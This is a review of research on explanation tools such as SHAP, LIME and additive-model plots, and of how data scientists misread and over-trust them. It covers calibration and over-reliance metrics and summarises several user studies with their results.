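# Explanation tools and overconfidence among expert users of AI models

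## Explanation tools and the measurement of over-trust

An explanation tool is software that gives reasons for a machine-learning model's outputs or describes the model's inner workings. Data scientists use such tools to check models before deployment, and doctors may see explanations beside a suggested diagnosis. AI safety researchers use related tools on language models, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features. Demand for these tools grew as practitioners turned to deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, whose calculations nobody can follow by reading them.

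The people who built the best-known explanation tools expected them to improve users' judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wrote that correctly interpreting a model's output "engenders appropriate user trust". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave the example of a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and can then decide whether to believe it. The opposing worry is over-trust, meaning more confidence in a model or tool than the evidence supports. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that data scientists misread and over-trusted two widely used tools. It is hard to tell at a glance how far that finding extends to other tools and other trained users, partly because researchers have used the word "trust" for several different quantities.

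### Post-hoc explanations and glass-box models

A glass-box model is simple enough for people to plot its parts and read them. Examples include short lists of if-then rules, linear regressions and generalised additive models (GAMs). A post-hoc explanation is one that software computes after training, for a model that people cannot read directly.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which generates many variants of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the variants nearest the original. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a kind of saliency map for image classifiers that highlights the areas of an image that matter most to the model's score for a given class.

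In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against post-hoc explanations. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original model, so an explanation simpler than its model must be wrong for some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, she adds, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust it for any input. A glass-box model avoids this problem because people read the calculation itself.

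Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that the claim that a glass-box model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified. Researchers had given that label to attention mechanisms, components of language models that weight some words more than others, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflect how the models reach their outputs. *Sibyl* (2021), a case study of screeners who assessed risk with a model's help, found that even a simple model caused confusion when its explanations cited factors with no clear bearing on risk.

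### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee proposed, divides one prediction among the model's input variables, which are the columns of data it receives. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff that several players earned together. In SHAP, the input variables are the players and the model's output is the payoff.

The calculation needs a number $v(S)$ for every subset $S$ of the variables: the output one would expect from the model if one knew only the values of the variables in $S$. With $n$ variables, the share of variable $i$ is

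$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the full set of variables. The bracket is the change in expected output when variable $i$ joins the variables already known. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$. In words, SHAP reveals the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one brings.

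Suppose a model estimates the probability that a borrower will default from two variables, A and B. The expected output is 0.2 with neither variable known, 0.5 with only A known, 0.3 with only B known, and 0.8 with both known. If A comes first, it raises the output from 0.2 to 0.5, a change of 0.3. If A comes after B, it raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8, a change of 0.5, so A's average contribution is 0.4. B adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes after A, an average of 0.2. The starting value of 0.2 plus the two averages equals the prediction of 0.8. A SHAP plot for this borrower would show a bar of 0.4 for A and a bar of 0.2 for B.

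Even here, the two bars don't show that A and B interact. A alone raises the output by 0.3 and B alone by 0.1, but together they raise it by 0.6. The extra 0.2 arises only when both values are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each variable one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley shares have three properties. The shares sum to the prediction, an absent variable gets zero, and a variable's share does not fall when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. The theorem specifies how to divide the numbers $v(S)$ but not how to obtain them. Thirty variables have over a billion subsets, so software approximates the shares. One common version, Kernel SHAP, also assumes the variables are independent when it fills in the unknown ones.

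Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that neither way of filling in the unknown variables is satisfactory. If the software ignores correlations, it feeds the model combinations of values that never occur in the data, so the explanation depends on how the model behaves where it had no training data. If the software respects correlations, the shares depend on which columns the analyst counts as separate variables. Their derivation, applied to the borrower above, shows this second problem. If a third column, C, is added as an exact copy of B, no prediction changes, but A's share rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 and B's falls from 0.20 to about 0.08, with another 0.08 going to C. An analyst who judges importance by the length of the bars would then consider B less important only because it was recorded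 twice.

Kumar and colleagues also show that an input's positive share does not mean that raising the input would raise the output. Their example is a model with one input, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ gets an output of 2, so the input's share is +2. That person might well conclude that a higher $x$ would give a higher score, but 2 is the maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower the score.

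### What one plot of an additive model shows

A GAM avoids most of these difficulties by its form. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, a paper on Microsoft's open-source package of the same name, write the model as

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome (for a yes-or-no outcome, the probability of yes), $\beta_0$ is a constant, and $f_j$ is a curve that the training procedure learns for variable $j$ alone. The link function $g$ converts $E[y]$ to a scale on which the variables' contributions add. To make a prediction, the software looks up each variable's value on its curve, sums the results and the constant, and converts the sum back.

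Each component plot shows one such curve. In the example from Nori and colleagues, the curve for age rises between 20 and 50, so over that range the model gives older people a higher probability, other inputs being equal. The curve fully describes how the model uses age, unless the model also has terms that combine age with another variable. Their software can add such pairwise terms to improve accuracy.

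The vertical axis is also easy to misread. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual scale is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A contribution of +0.6 on that scale raises a probability of 25% to about 38%, but raises a probability of 88% only to about 93%. It is therefore badly wrong to read 0.6 as "sixty points more likely", or to expect the same height on the curve to mean the same change in probability for everyone. The curve describes the model, which may have picked up an accident of the data. It does not show what would happen to a real person who grew older.

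Choosing a glass-box model need not reduce accuracy much. On five tabular datasets, Nori and colleagues' GAM matched or came close to the accuracy of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, though they developed the GAM themselves and ran every method on default settings.

### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case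 here, since its faithfulness has legal consequences.

Fidelity is narrower than faithfulness. When an explanation is itself a small model that produces outputs, its fidelity is how often those outputs match the original model's. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) measures it like ordinary accuracy, with the original model's outputs in place of the truth. High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the predictions fairly well while naming a variable the model never uses. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model containing race to COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended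 on race.

Users may want something other than faithfulness or fidelity, which concern only the model. The screeners in *Sibyl* mostly wanted information that was accurate about the case in front of them. An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a bad model and still be wrong about the case.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model's calculation, so experimenters can't establish faithfulness by comparing decisions made with and without the explanation. In their hypothetical example, a tool highlights the words in a text that supposedly led to a model's output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Users soon find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs, and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with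 the model's calculation. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject asking people whether an explanation seems faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model. The remaining option is to test the explanation against the model, for instance by deleting the words it ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes.

They disagree with Rudin about how strict to be. They think anyone is unlikely to find strict faithfulness, and that researchers should instead work out for which models and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The disagreement is mainly about whether a user can know where the errors are. A method that is wrong for one tenth of inputs is usable if the tool can mark that tenth, and much less usable if it cannot.

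An explanation can also be true but leave out nearly everything of interest. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps show where in the image the relevant evidence lies, but not how the network uses it.

### What "trust" can refer to

An analyst looking at a SHAP plot for a loan application that a model has marked for rejection may be confident that she has read the bars correctly, that the bars describe what the model computed, and that the model will perform well on new applicants. She may also accept this particular rejection. Studies often merge these into a single "trust" score, but each can change without the others changing. For example, the analyst can correctly read a plot that misrepresents what the model computed. She can also lose confidence in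 the model after spotting an absurd variable, but accept the rejection anyway because she has no time to examine the file herself.

Parts of this distinction appear in earlier work. Ribeiro and colleagues separated trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) addressed trust in the explanation itself, which is uncertain because LIME depends on a random sample of neighbouring inputs. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly.

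Each kind of confidence also needs its own standard, because a rating of six out of seven can't be judged too high or too low without one. For confidence in one's own reading of a plot, the standard is a scored test of what the plot shows. For confidence in an explanation, it is a test of faithfulness, and for confidence in a model, it is performance on data like those the model will be used on. To judge whether people accept outputs too readily, researchers need to know whether those outputs were correct. An experiment that reports only that ratings rose when people saw explanations has therefore not shown over-trust, since the model may have deserved the higher rating.

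### Calibration, over-reliance and under-reliance

Calibration is agreement between how sure people say they are and how often they are right. Its simplest measure is the gap between average stated confidence and the proportion of correct answers. Someone who claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Averaging can conceal miscalibration. Suppose a person is 90% sure on fifty questions, 50% sure on another fifty, and right on 70% of each. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the gap is zero, yet every individual judgement is off by 20 points. To catch this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and average the size of the gaps:

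$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|c_k - a_k\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of answers, $n_k$ is the number in group $k$, $c_k$ is their average confidence, and $a_k$ is the proportion of them that are correct. In the example, the result is 0.2.

Over-reliance and under-reliance concern decisions. Over-reliance is accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. As rates:

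$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}} \qquad \text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

Studies count over-reliance in different ways, and definitions can vary even within one paper. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, a table of cases counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. A formula in the appendix counts only people who began with the right answer and changed it, as a share of all initial disagreements with the advice. Two published over-reliance rates may therefore differ because they use different denominators.

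The plain rates can count coincidental agreement as over-reliance. A radiologist who would have missed a tumour unaided counts as over-reliant if she agrees with a model that also misses it, even though the model may not have influenced her. To separate influence from coincidence, most of the experiments in the review ask people for an answer before and after they see the model's output. Researchers can then compute relative AI reliance, which is how often people switch to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the model was wrong.

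### How average accuracy can hide over-reliance

The most common measure in that review, reported by 16 of the 22 studies, was the accuracy of people's final decisions. This measure combines the two kinds of error in proportions that depend on how often the model is wrong.

An invented example shows the effect. People make a yes-or-no decision with a model's output in front of them, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer. Without explanations they follow 85% of right outputs and override 50% of wrong ones. With explanations they follow 95% of right outputs and override only 30% of wrong ones. If the model errs in a proportion $e$ of cases, final accuracy is

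$$\text{without explanations: } 0.85(1-e) + 0.50e \qquad \text{with explanations: } 0.95(1-e) + 0.30e$$

For 1,000 decisions this gives:

| Model's error rate | Explanations | Right outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no | 120 | 100 | 78% |
| 20% | yes | 40 | 140 | 82% |
| 50% | no | 75 | 250 | 67.5% |
| 50% | yes | 25 | 350 | 62.5% |

With a model that errs in a fifth of cases, explanations raise accuracy by four points but make people worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Reporting only the accuracy gain would make the explanations look successful. Without explanations, people accept 85% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones, a difference of 35 points. With explanations, they accept 95% and 70%, a difference of 25 points. Out of 200 wrong outputs, they now accept 140 instead of 100. Accuracy still rises because people agree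 with the model more often, whether it is right or wrong, and this model is usually right.

The average effect of explanations changes sign when the gain on right outputs equals the loss on wrong ones: $0.10(1-e) = 0.20e$, or $e = 1/3$. Explanations help on average when the model's error rate is below one third and harm when it is above. Two experimenters could therefore publish opposite conclusions from identical user behaviour if one makes the model wrong in half the trials and the other in a fifth. An accuracy gain measured in the laboratory also may not hold in a clinic where the model errs more often.

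Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. In many settings, accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one, for example when the output is an all-clear on a scan. If accepting a wrong output does twice as much harm, the break-even error rate in the example falls from one third to one fifth, so the four-point gain at a 20% error rate brings no net benefit. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even rate falls to one in 21, just under 5%.

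## How data scientists read SHAP and glass-box plots

An explanation tool can improve a decision only if its user reads it correctly, and data scientists should be better at this than most people. Kaur and colleagues tested them on SHAP and on GAMs from Microsoft's InterpretML package. They asked six data scientists at a large technology company which problems they met most often in their work, built those problems into an exercise, and watched eleven others work through it. They then surveyed 197 people. Three of the researchers, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, had also co-written the paper that introduced InterpretML, so the team was comparing its own tool with someone else's, but it registered the survey's main comparisons before analysing the data.

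### Six problems in a model of income

The eleven participants each received a notebook with data from the 1994 US census and a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM, and the other five had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model with almost the same accuracy (0.904 against 0.907). Everyone had a printed tutorial and three kinds of plot: a ranking of the input variables across the dataset, a plot of one variable's effect, and a breakdown of a single prediction.

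One problem concerned missing ages. Analysts often replace missing values with the column's average, which does harm if values are missing more often in one group than in another. Kaur and colleagues imitated this by changing the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the people who earned over $50,000. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in the data really are 38 and 300 of them are high earners. Changing the ages of another 800 high earners to 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 30% to 61% (1,100 of 1,800). The model learns this jump, and the plot for age shows a spike at 38. A careful reader would suspect the data, since it is hard to think of anything that would raise pay only at 38.

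The data also recorded education twice, once in words and once as a number. As with the copied column that Kumar and colleagues analysed, this splits the credit for education between two bars and makes education look less important than it is.

| Problem | What participants met | Found by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age set to 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal workers listed under three names | 1 |
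| Redundant variables | Education recorded twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours grouped as 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 |
| Changes over time | A question about whether the 1994 model would work today | 10 |
| Too few cases to debug from | A request to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Participants found a reported average of 2.5 of the six problems, which overstates how well they did. The last two rows of the table account for 18 of the 29 successes, but they are not faults hidden in the data, and anyone could doubt a model built on 1994 data without looking at a plot. Participants found the other four problems 11 times out of a possible 44, an average of one per person. Strict marking can't explain the misses, because Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests.

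The same people rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. The difference between 5.6 out of 7 and 2.5 out of 6 can't simply be called overconfidence, because the two numbers measure different things. A person can read the age plot accurately and never ask why it looks like that. One GAM user noted that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence, admitted not knowing why, and decided that it made sense. A SHAP user ran a statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and gave confidence ratings of 7. The agreement was weak evidence, because the test and the SHAP plot both used the same altered column.

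Two of the eleven data scientists, by contrast, were critical of the tools. One complained that the visualisation came with no interpretation. The other could not work out how the tool calculated SHAP values, wanted to go back and check every earlier answer, and ended up doubting that it was an interpretability tool at all. Average scores on a standard trust questionnaire rose only slightly, from 3.70 before the exercise to 3.90 after it.

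### What people thought the axes measured

The survey came closer to testing whether people could read the plots. It used the same data, models and tools. The 197 people who gave usable answers all rated their machine-learning experience at 3 or more out of 7. Four multiple-choice questions had correct answers. One, for example, asked which variable ranked third in the plot. Kaur and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words what the axes stood for.

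One axis of every plot is a score. In a plot of a single prediction, the score is how much one variable moved the model's output for that person, usually in log-odds. In a plot that ranks variables, the score is an average. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) explains that the usual method averages the absolute size of a variable's contribution to each prediction over the training data. A variable that raises the output by 0.3 for half the people and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half therefore scores 0.3. So does a variable that moves the output by 3 for one person in ten and not at all for the rest, and the plot shows two equal bars. *Summarize with Caution* argues that over-reliance on such averages may be especially harmful when people use the plots to check a model for fairness.

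Very few participants could explain any of this:

| Description of the score axis | Single prediction | One variable | Ranking of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| No understanding | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

People in the bottom row often mistook the score for the model's prediction or for the person's actual income class. With a SHAP plot, that would mean reading a contribution of 0.6 as a 60% chance of a high income. The third row is weaker evidence of misunderstanding. Participants typed these answers near the end of an online survey of about 44 minutes, so someone who wrote only "SHAP value" may have known more.

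GAM users answered the multiple-choice questions more accurately than SHAP users, were more confident in their understanding, and reported less mental effort. However, people can do well on these questions without understanding the plot. For example, they can name the third-longest bar without knowing what the score means.

That result favours InterpretML's GAMs over the SHAP package, but the reason is unclear because the two groups looked at different models as well as different plots. Part of the problem may be SHAP's force plot, which places all the contributions to a single prediction along one horizontal line. A participant in the first study complained that nobody could judge the size of a contribution from it without calipers. In 2026, Collaris, Liang and Willemsen reported two experiments with 546 participants in which bar charts and waterfall plots (which stack the contributions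 step by step) worked equally well, while force plots seemed to do worse regardless of people's skills and experience. But *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) studied readers who are not machine-learning experts and found almost no gap, with average comprehension scores of 38.7 for force plots and 39.7 for waterfall plots.

### Scrambled plots

Kaur and colleagues gave false explanations to about half of the survey's participants. They left the models unchanged but rearranged the variable names in the ranking and in the single-prediction plots, so that the variables with the least influence appeared to have the most.

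People who saw the scrambled plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, and the GAM users among them were more sceptical than the SHAP users. Kaur and colleagues call the drop reassuring because it means that charts alone were not enough to convince people. But the fault was in the explanation, and confidence that the explanation was reasonable did not differ detectably between the groups. Participants who saw a nonsensical ranking seem to have believed it and thought less of the model. If they had been checking the tool as well as the model, both ratings should have fallen.

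The study found no difference, but it could have missed a small drop. With 100 people seeing normal plots and 97 seeing scrambled ones, it had only a 50% chance of detecting a gap of 0.28 standard deviations.

Scrambling also made no detectable difference to how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or to how many voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. Few did in any group. Across the whole survey, 18.3% gave low ratings for deployment and 14.2% were neutral, which leaves about two thirds in favour. One participant with scrambled SHAP plots said it made sense that a college education, a private-sector job, marriage and being white together indicated a high income. Another, with normal plots, would have deployed the model because its performance figures looked good. Those figures were unreliable if the test data also contained the altered ages, because being 38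 would have helped the model guess the answer.

Other research on false explanations has also produced mixed results. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some studies found that even incorrect explanations increased trust, while others found that nonsensical ones reduced it. The survey suggests that these findings may differ partly because of what participants were asked, since the same scrambled plots lowered trust when the question was about the model but left it unchanged when the question was about the explanation or deployment.

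### Confidence, experience and the missing comparison

Survey respondents who said they understood the plots also tended to read them more accurately. The correlation was 0.49, which is fairly strong for a single rating and a four-question test. This is one of the survey results that count against describing the experts as simply overconfident.

The correlation of 0.49 does not show that participants were well calibrated. A correlation compares participants with one another and does not measure their overall level of confidence, so it would still be 0.49 if everyone had rated their understanding one point higher. To measure calibration, Kaur and colleagues would have needed confidence as a probability of being right, but they asked for a rating from 1 to 7.

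People who had used machine learning for longer, and people who used it more in their daily work, read the plots more accurately. Those with longer experience and those who read the plots more accurately also tended to give the model lower deployment ratings, which was appropriate because it had been trained on faulty data. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* reports a similar pattern with biased models, where people who understood the plots better trusted the models less.

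However, the effect of experience on confidence was small. Kaur and colleagues describe experience as "strongly negatively correlated" with confidence in the explanations (−0.17) and in the models (−0.27), but squaring these correlations shows that experience accounts for about 3% of the variation in the first rating and 7% in the second. The correlations are statistically significant because the sample was large enough to detect weak relationships, and the analysis was exploratory, outside the registered plan. Individual cases also fit a weak relationship better than a strong one. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years saw no problems in scrambled plots.

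The study's largest gap is that all 208 people, in both parts, used an explanation tool. It therefore shows that data scientists misread the plots and approved of a faulty model, but not that the plots caused this. People given the same model and only a table of performance figures might have found fewer of the planted faults and been just as willing to deploy it. A later experiment with a control group examined this possibility.

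### A near-replication at a Dutch bank

The closest study to a replication is a master's thesis from Delft, *Understanding Data Scientists’ use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021). Baghele gave ten data scientists at the bank ING a similar exercise, with five using SHAP and five using a GAM. The data described applicants for credit secured on their homes. In place of the false ages, Baghele set a variable called average months in file to its mean of 78 for 10% of the good borrowers.

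Nine of the ten data scientists at the bank noticed the spike at 78, compared with four of eleven in the original study. They did much worse with faults that leave no such mark on a plot. Both studies included duplicate categories, redundant variables and arbitrary categories, which participants found 4 times out of 30 at the bank and 7 times out of 33 in the original. The bank's participants each found about two of the seven problems. Their average confidence in their understanding was 4.9 out of 7, somewhat lower than the 5.6 in the original study.

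The two studies differed most clearly in participants' willingness to deploy the model. The average rating at the bank was only 2.85 out of 7. Participants there said that the model's accuracy was too low, that they could not see how the variables correlated, and that they did not fully understand the explanations. The complaint about accuracy makes the two studies hard to compare, because the income models were about 90% accurate and participants who used them had no such obvious reason to refuse.

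Baghele reports little over-reliance on the tools but much of what the thesis calls disuse, in which people noticed something odd and did not pursue it. Part of this difference comes from how behavior is labeled. One GAM user asked why the jump at 78 was there, left the question open, and rated both their understanding and the reasonableness of the explanation at 7, which also counts as over-trust. The difference is also uncertain because participants thought aloud in front of the researcher, which may have made them more careful, and because one person coded all the interviews. Baghele suspects that more familiar variables would have led to more misuse, since people have their own ideas of how age or education should affect the outcome.

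Four of the ten wanted to check the explanations with colleagues on the business side before accepting them, which neither exercise allowed. Such checks are apparently normal practice. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and found that interpreting a model often involves people in different roles, who compare their understanding of it and build trust in one another as well as in the model. A colleague who knows the business might catch a fault that a lone data scientist explains away, but the experiments can't show how often that happens.

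Confusion also leads some readers to distrust the tool. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) studied what experts require of explanations under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. Some participants found SHAP plots confusing or too difficult, and two thought the plots might mislead. Readers over-trust the tool only if they are confused and carry on regardless, or do not notice that they are confused.

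### When confidence matches reading and when it does not

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, compared readers of SHAP plots with readers of LIME plots. The 46 participants had technical backgrounds and experience in data science, but 34 were new to explanation tools. The model sorted Boston homes into three price classes using five variables. In a trial run, people had relied on their existing beliefs about factors such as crime rates, so the researchers renamed the variables F1 to F5 to make participants rely almost entirely on the plots.

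Participants studied three explained examples and then answered questions about how the variables affected two new cases. Overall scores for SHAP and LIME did not differ significantly. But the average score with SHAP fell from 8.18 on the first case to 5.55 on the second, where the model's output was less certain.

The researchers asked 20 people which of the two cases had been harder. Fifteen said the first, and one explained that by the second case it was clear how to use the plots. None of the fifteen answered the second case's questions correctly. This is more direct evidence of misplaced confidence than anything in the 2020 study, because people found the same questions easier that they got wrong.

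Participants also guessed the model's output for two homes it had misclassified. SHAP readers got 15 of 44 guesses right and LIME readers 20 of 48. After participants saw explanations of other misclassified homes and of counterfactual cases, SHAP readers got 23 right and LIME readers 31. Jalali and colleagues conclude that tools should show such cases. The advice is plausible, but participants answered the same questions about the same homes both times, so practice may account for some of the gain.

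At the end, the researchers asked people how confident they had felt and sorted the answers into high, average and low. For SHAP, confidence matched the scores and more experienced people did better, which agrees with the 2020 survey. For LIME, confidence didn't match the scores: the median comprehension score was 14 for people with average confidence, 11 for low and 10 for high. Less experienced LIME readers also outscored more experienced ones, who often answered faster. Each of these confidence groups had at most ten members, so the LIME figures could easily differ in another sample. Still, they show that the correlation of 0.49 can't be assumed for every tool.

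Some of the misreading came from the scale of the SHAP plots, which adjusted to each case, so a variable could have a long bar even when every contribution was tiny. Eight SHAP readers said the changing scale had misled them. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, one participant had called mismatched scales a "cardinal sin", but many others did not notice them and misjudged the contributions as a result. Fixed scales would be an easy improvement.

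Another possible remedy is to put a written explanation beside the plot. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested this on 128 participants, using text generated by a language model. Average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Both are self-ratings, though, and the fifteen people who found the second case easier would presumably have reported better understanding too.

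### Trust drawn from a tool's popularity

Several of the eleven participants Kaur and colleagues observed trusted the tools partly because other people used them. One guessed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another did not fully understand SHAP values but reasoned that such a popular tool must show them for a good reason. A third participant trusted the GAM plots more because no other software had offered anything like them.

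It is reasonable to treat a package's popularity as some evidence that the software calculates what its documentation describes, because among thousands of users someone has probably noticed the worst bugs. But popularity is not evidence that a particular model is sound or that a particular reader has understood the plot. The participant who did not grasp SHAP values relied on the tool's reputation, which could not make up for their own lack of understanding.

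It is not clear how often data scientists trust a tool because it is popular. The evidence from the 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues consists of remarks by a few people. Baghele says the study found a positive correlation between a tool's popularity and users' trust, but Kaur and colleagues report no such figure. None of the ten data scientists at the bank based an answer on a tool's popularity.

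Popularity influences which tool people choose. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing a method, and 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity, and 29.4% rigorous research behind it. If nearly half of users adopt a method partly because others have, its popularity is weaker evidence of its quality than it appears.

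In the same survey, 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. About three quarters nevertheless found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin and a co-author of the 2020 study, acknowledge that people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), based on interviews with 15 experts who work on language software, found less satisfaction. The experts mentioned SHAP most often (eight users), followed by LIME (seven), but only four of the 15 said their methods met their goals.

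## Practitioners with explanation tools compared with practitioners without them

In *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024), Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added a group without an explanation tool, which an earlier study led by Kaur with different co-authors (2020) had lacked. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data and gave 119 machine-learning practitioners the same census data on income, again with false ages and education recorded twice.

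Each participant had an online notebook with one of five set-ups. Twenty-five people had a boosted-tree model and no ready-made explanations. Another 24 had a GAM with its plots, and 25 had SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model. The other two groups had interactive dashboards that let them filter the data, edit a person's record and see how the prediction changed. Twenty-two people used Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard with the GAM, and 23 used Google's What-If Tool with the SHAP explanations. Everyone answered the same five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

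### Bounded rationality and satisficing

Kaur and colleagues expected the plots to make people less accurate because of bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people reason sensibly, but within limits on their time, information and mental capacity. People cannot compare every option, so they satisfice, meaning they choose one that is good enough. For example, a person using a food delivery app may order one of the highest-rated dishes without reading the whole menu.

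Satisficing often works well, but it fails when the rule of thumb behind it is wrong. Kaur and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. The model predicts that a 37-year-old passenger survived, and the reader has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. A reader who reasons that older passengers were less likely to survive might change the age to 70, but that would not work because this passenger was travelling first class.

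The team predicted that people with static plots would spend less time and effort, open fewer hints, and choose plausible but less accurate answers. It hoped that people with the dashboards would spend more time and answer more accurately, because earlier research had suggested that interactive features encourage people to think more carefully.

Bounded rationality implies these predictions only if we also assume that a ready-made plot makes people feel sooner that they have understood enough. The argument needs this assumption because people without plots have limited time and attention too, as Kaur and colleagues accept. Other psychological causes could produce the same behaviour, and the experiment did not test the possible causes against one another.

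### Five types of answer

Each question had five possible answers, each of a different type. In one question, participants saw a person's input values and a plot of how much each value contributed to the model's prediction, with the prediction cropped out. They had to say what the model had predicted and why.

| Type of answer | Answer to this question | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Over $50,000, because the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones | Right |
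| Plausible and accurate | Over $50,000, because this person's values are ones that have a positive influence in the plots of single variables | Right |
| Visually plausible but inaccurate | $50,000 or less, because the intercept has a large negative influence | Wrong |
| Heuristically plausible but inaccurate | $50,000 or less, because the person has never married | Wrong |
| Inaccurate | $50,000 or less, because the negative contributions outweigh the positive ones | Wrong |

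The intercept is the constant to which the model adds the contributions. Kaur and colleagues wrote the third answer to tempt people who focus on whatever stands out in the plot, and the fourth for people who rely on general beliefs about income.

### Faster and less accurate

| Average | No tool | GAM plots | SHAP plots | Explanation Dashboard | What-If Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes for the questions | 19.65 | 3.90 | 4.63 | 3.25 | 4.64 |
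| Right answers | 59.2% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 40.9% | 41.7% |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 4.47 | 4.72 |
| Hints opened (out of 5) | 3.08 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 3.18 | 3.52 |

People without a tool got about three of the five questions right, and people with one got about two. The group without a tool did significantly better than each of the other four groups. Kaur and colleagues describe the difference as 17%, meaning 17 percentage points, or slightly less than one question.

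The difference in time is harder to interpret. People without a tool had to find or write code for most of the plots they wanted, which is work that explanation tools are partly meant to save. Times in the group without a tool also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.34 minutes. The faster groups' speed would have been an advantage if they had been equally accurate.

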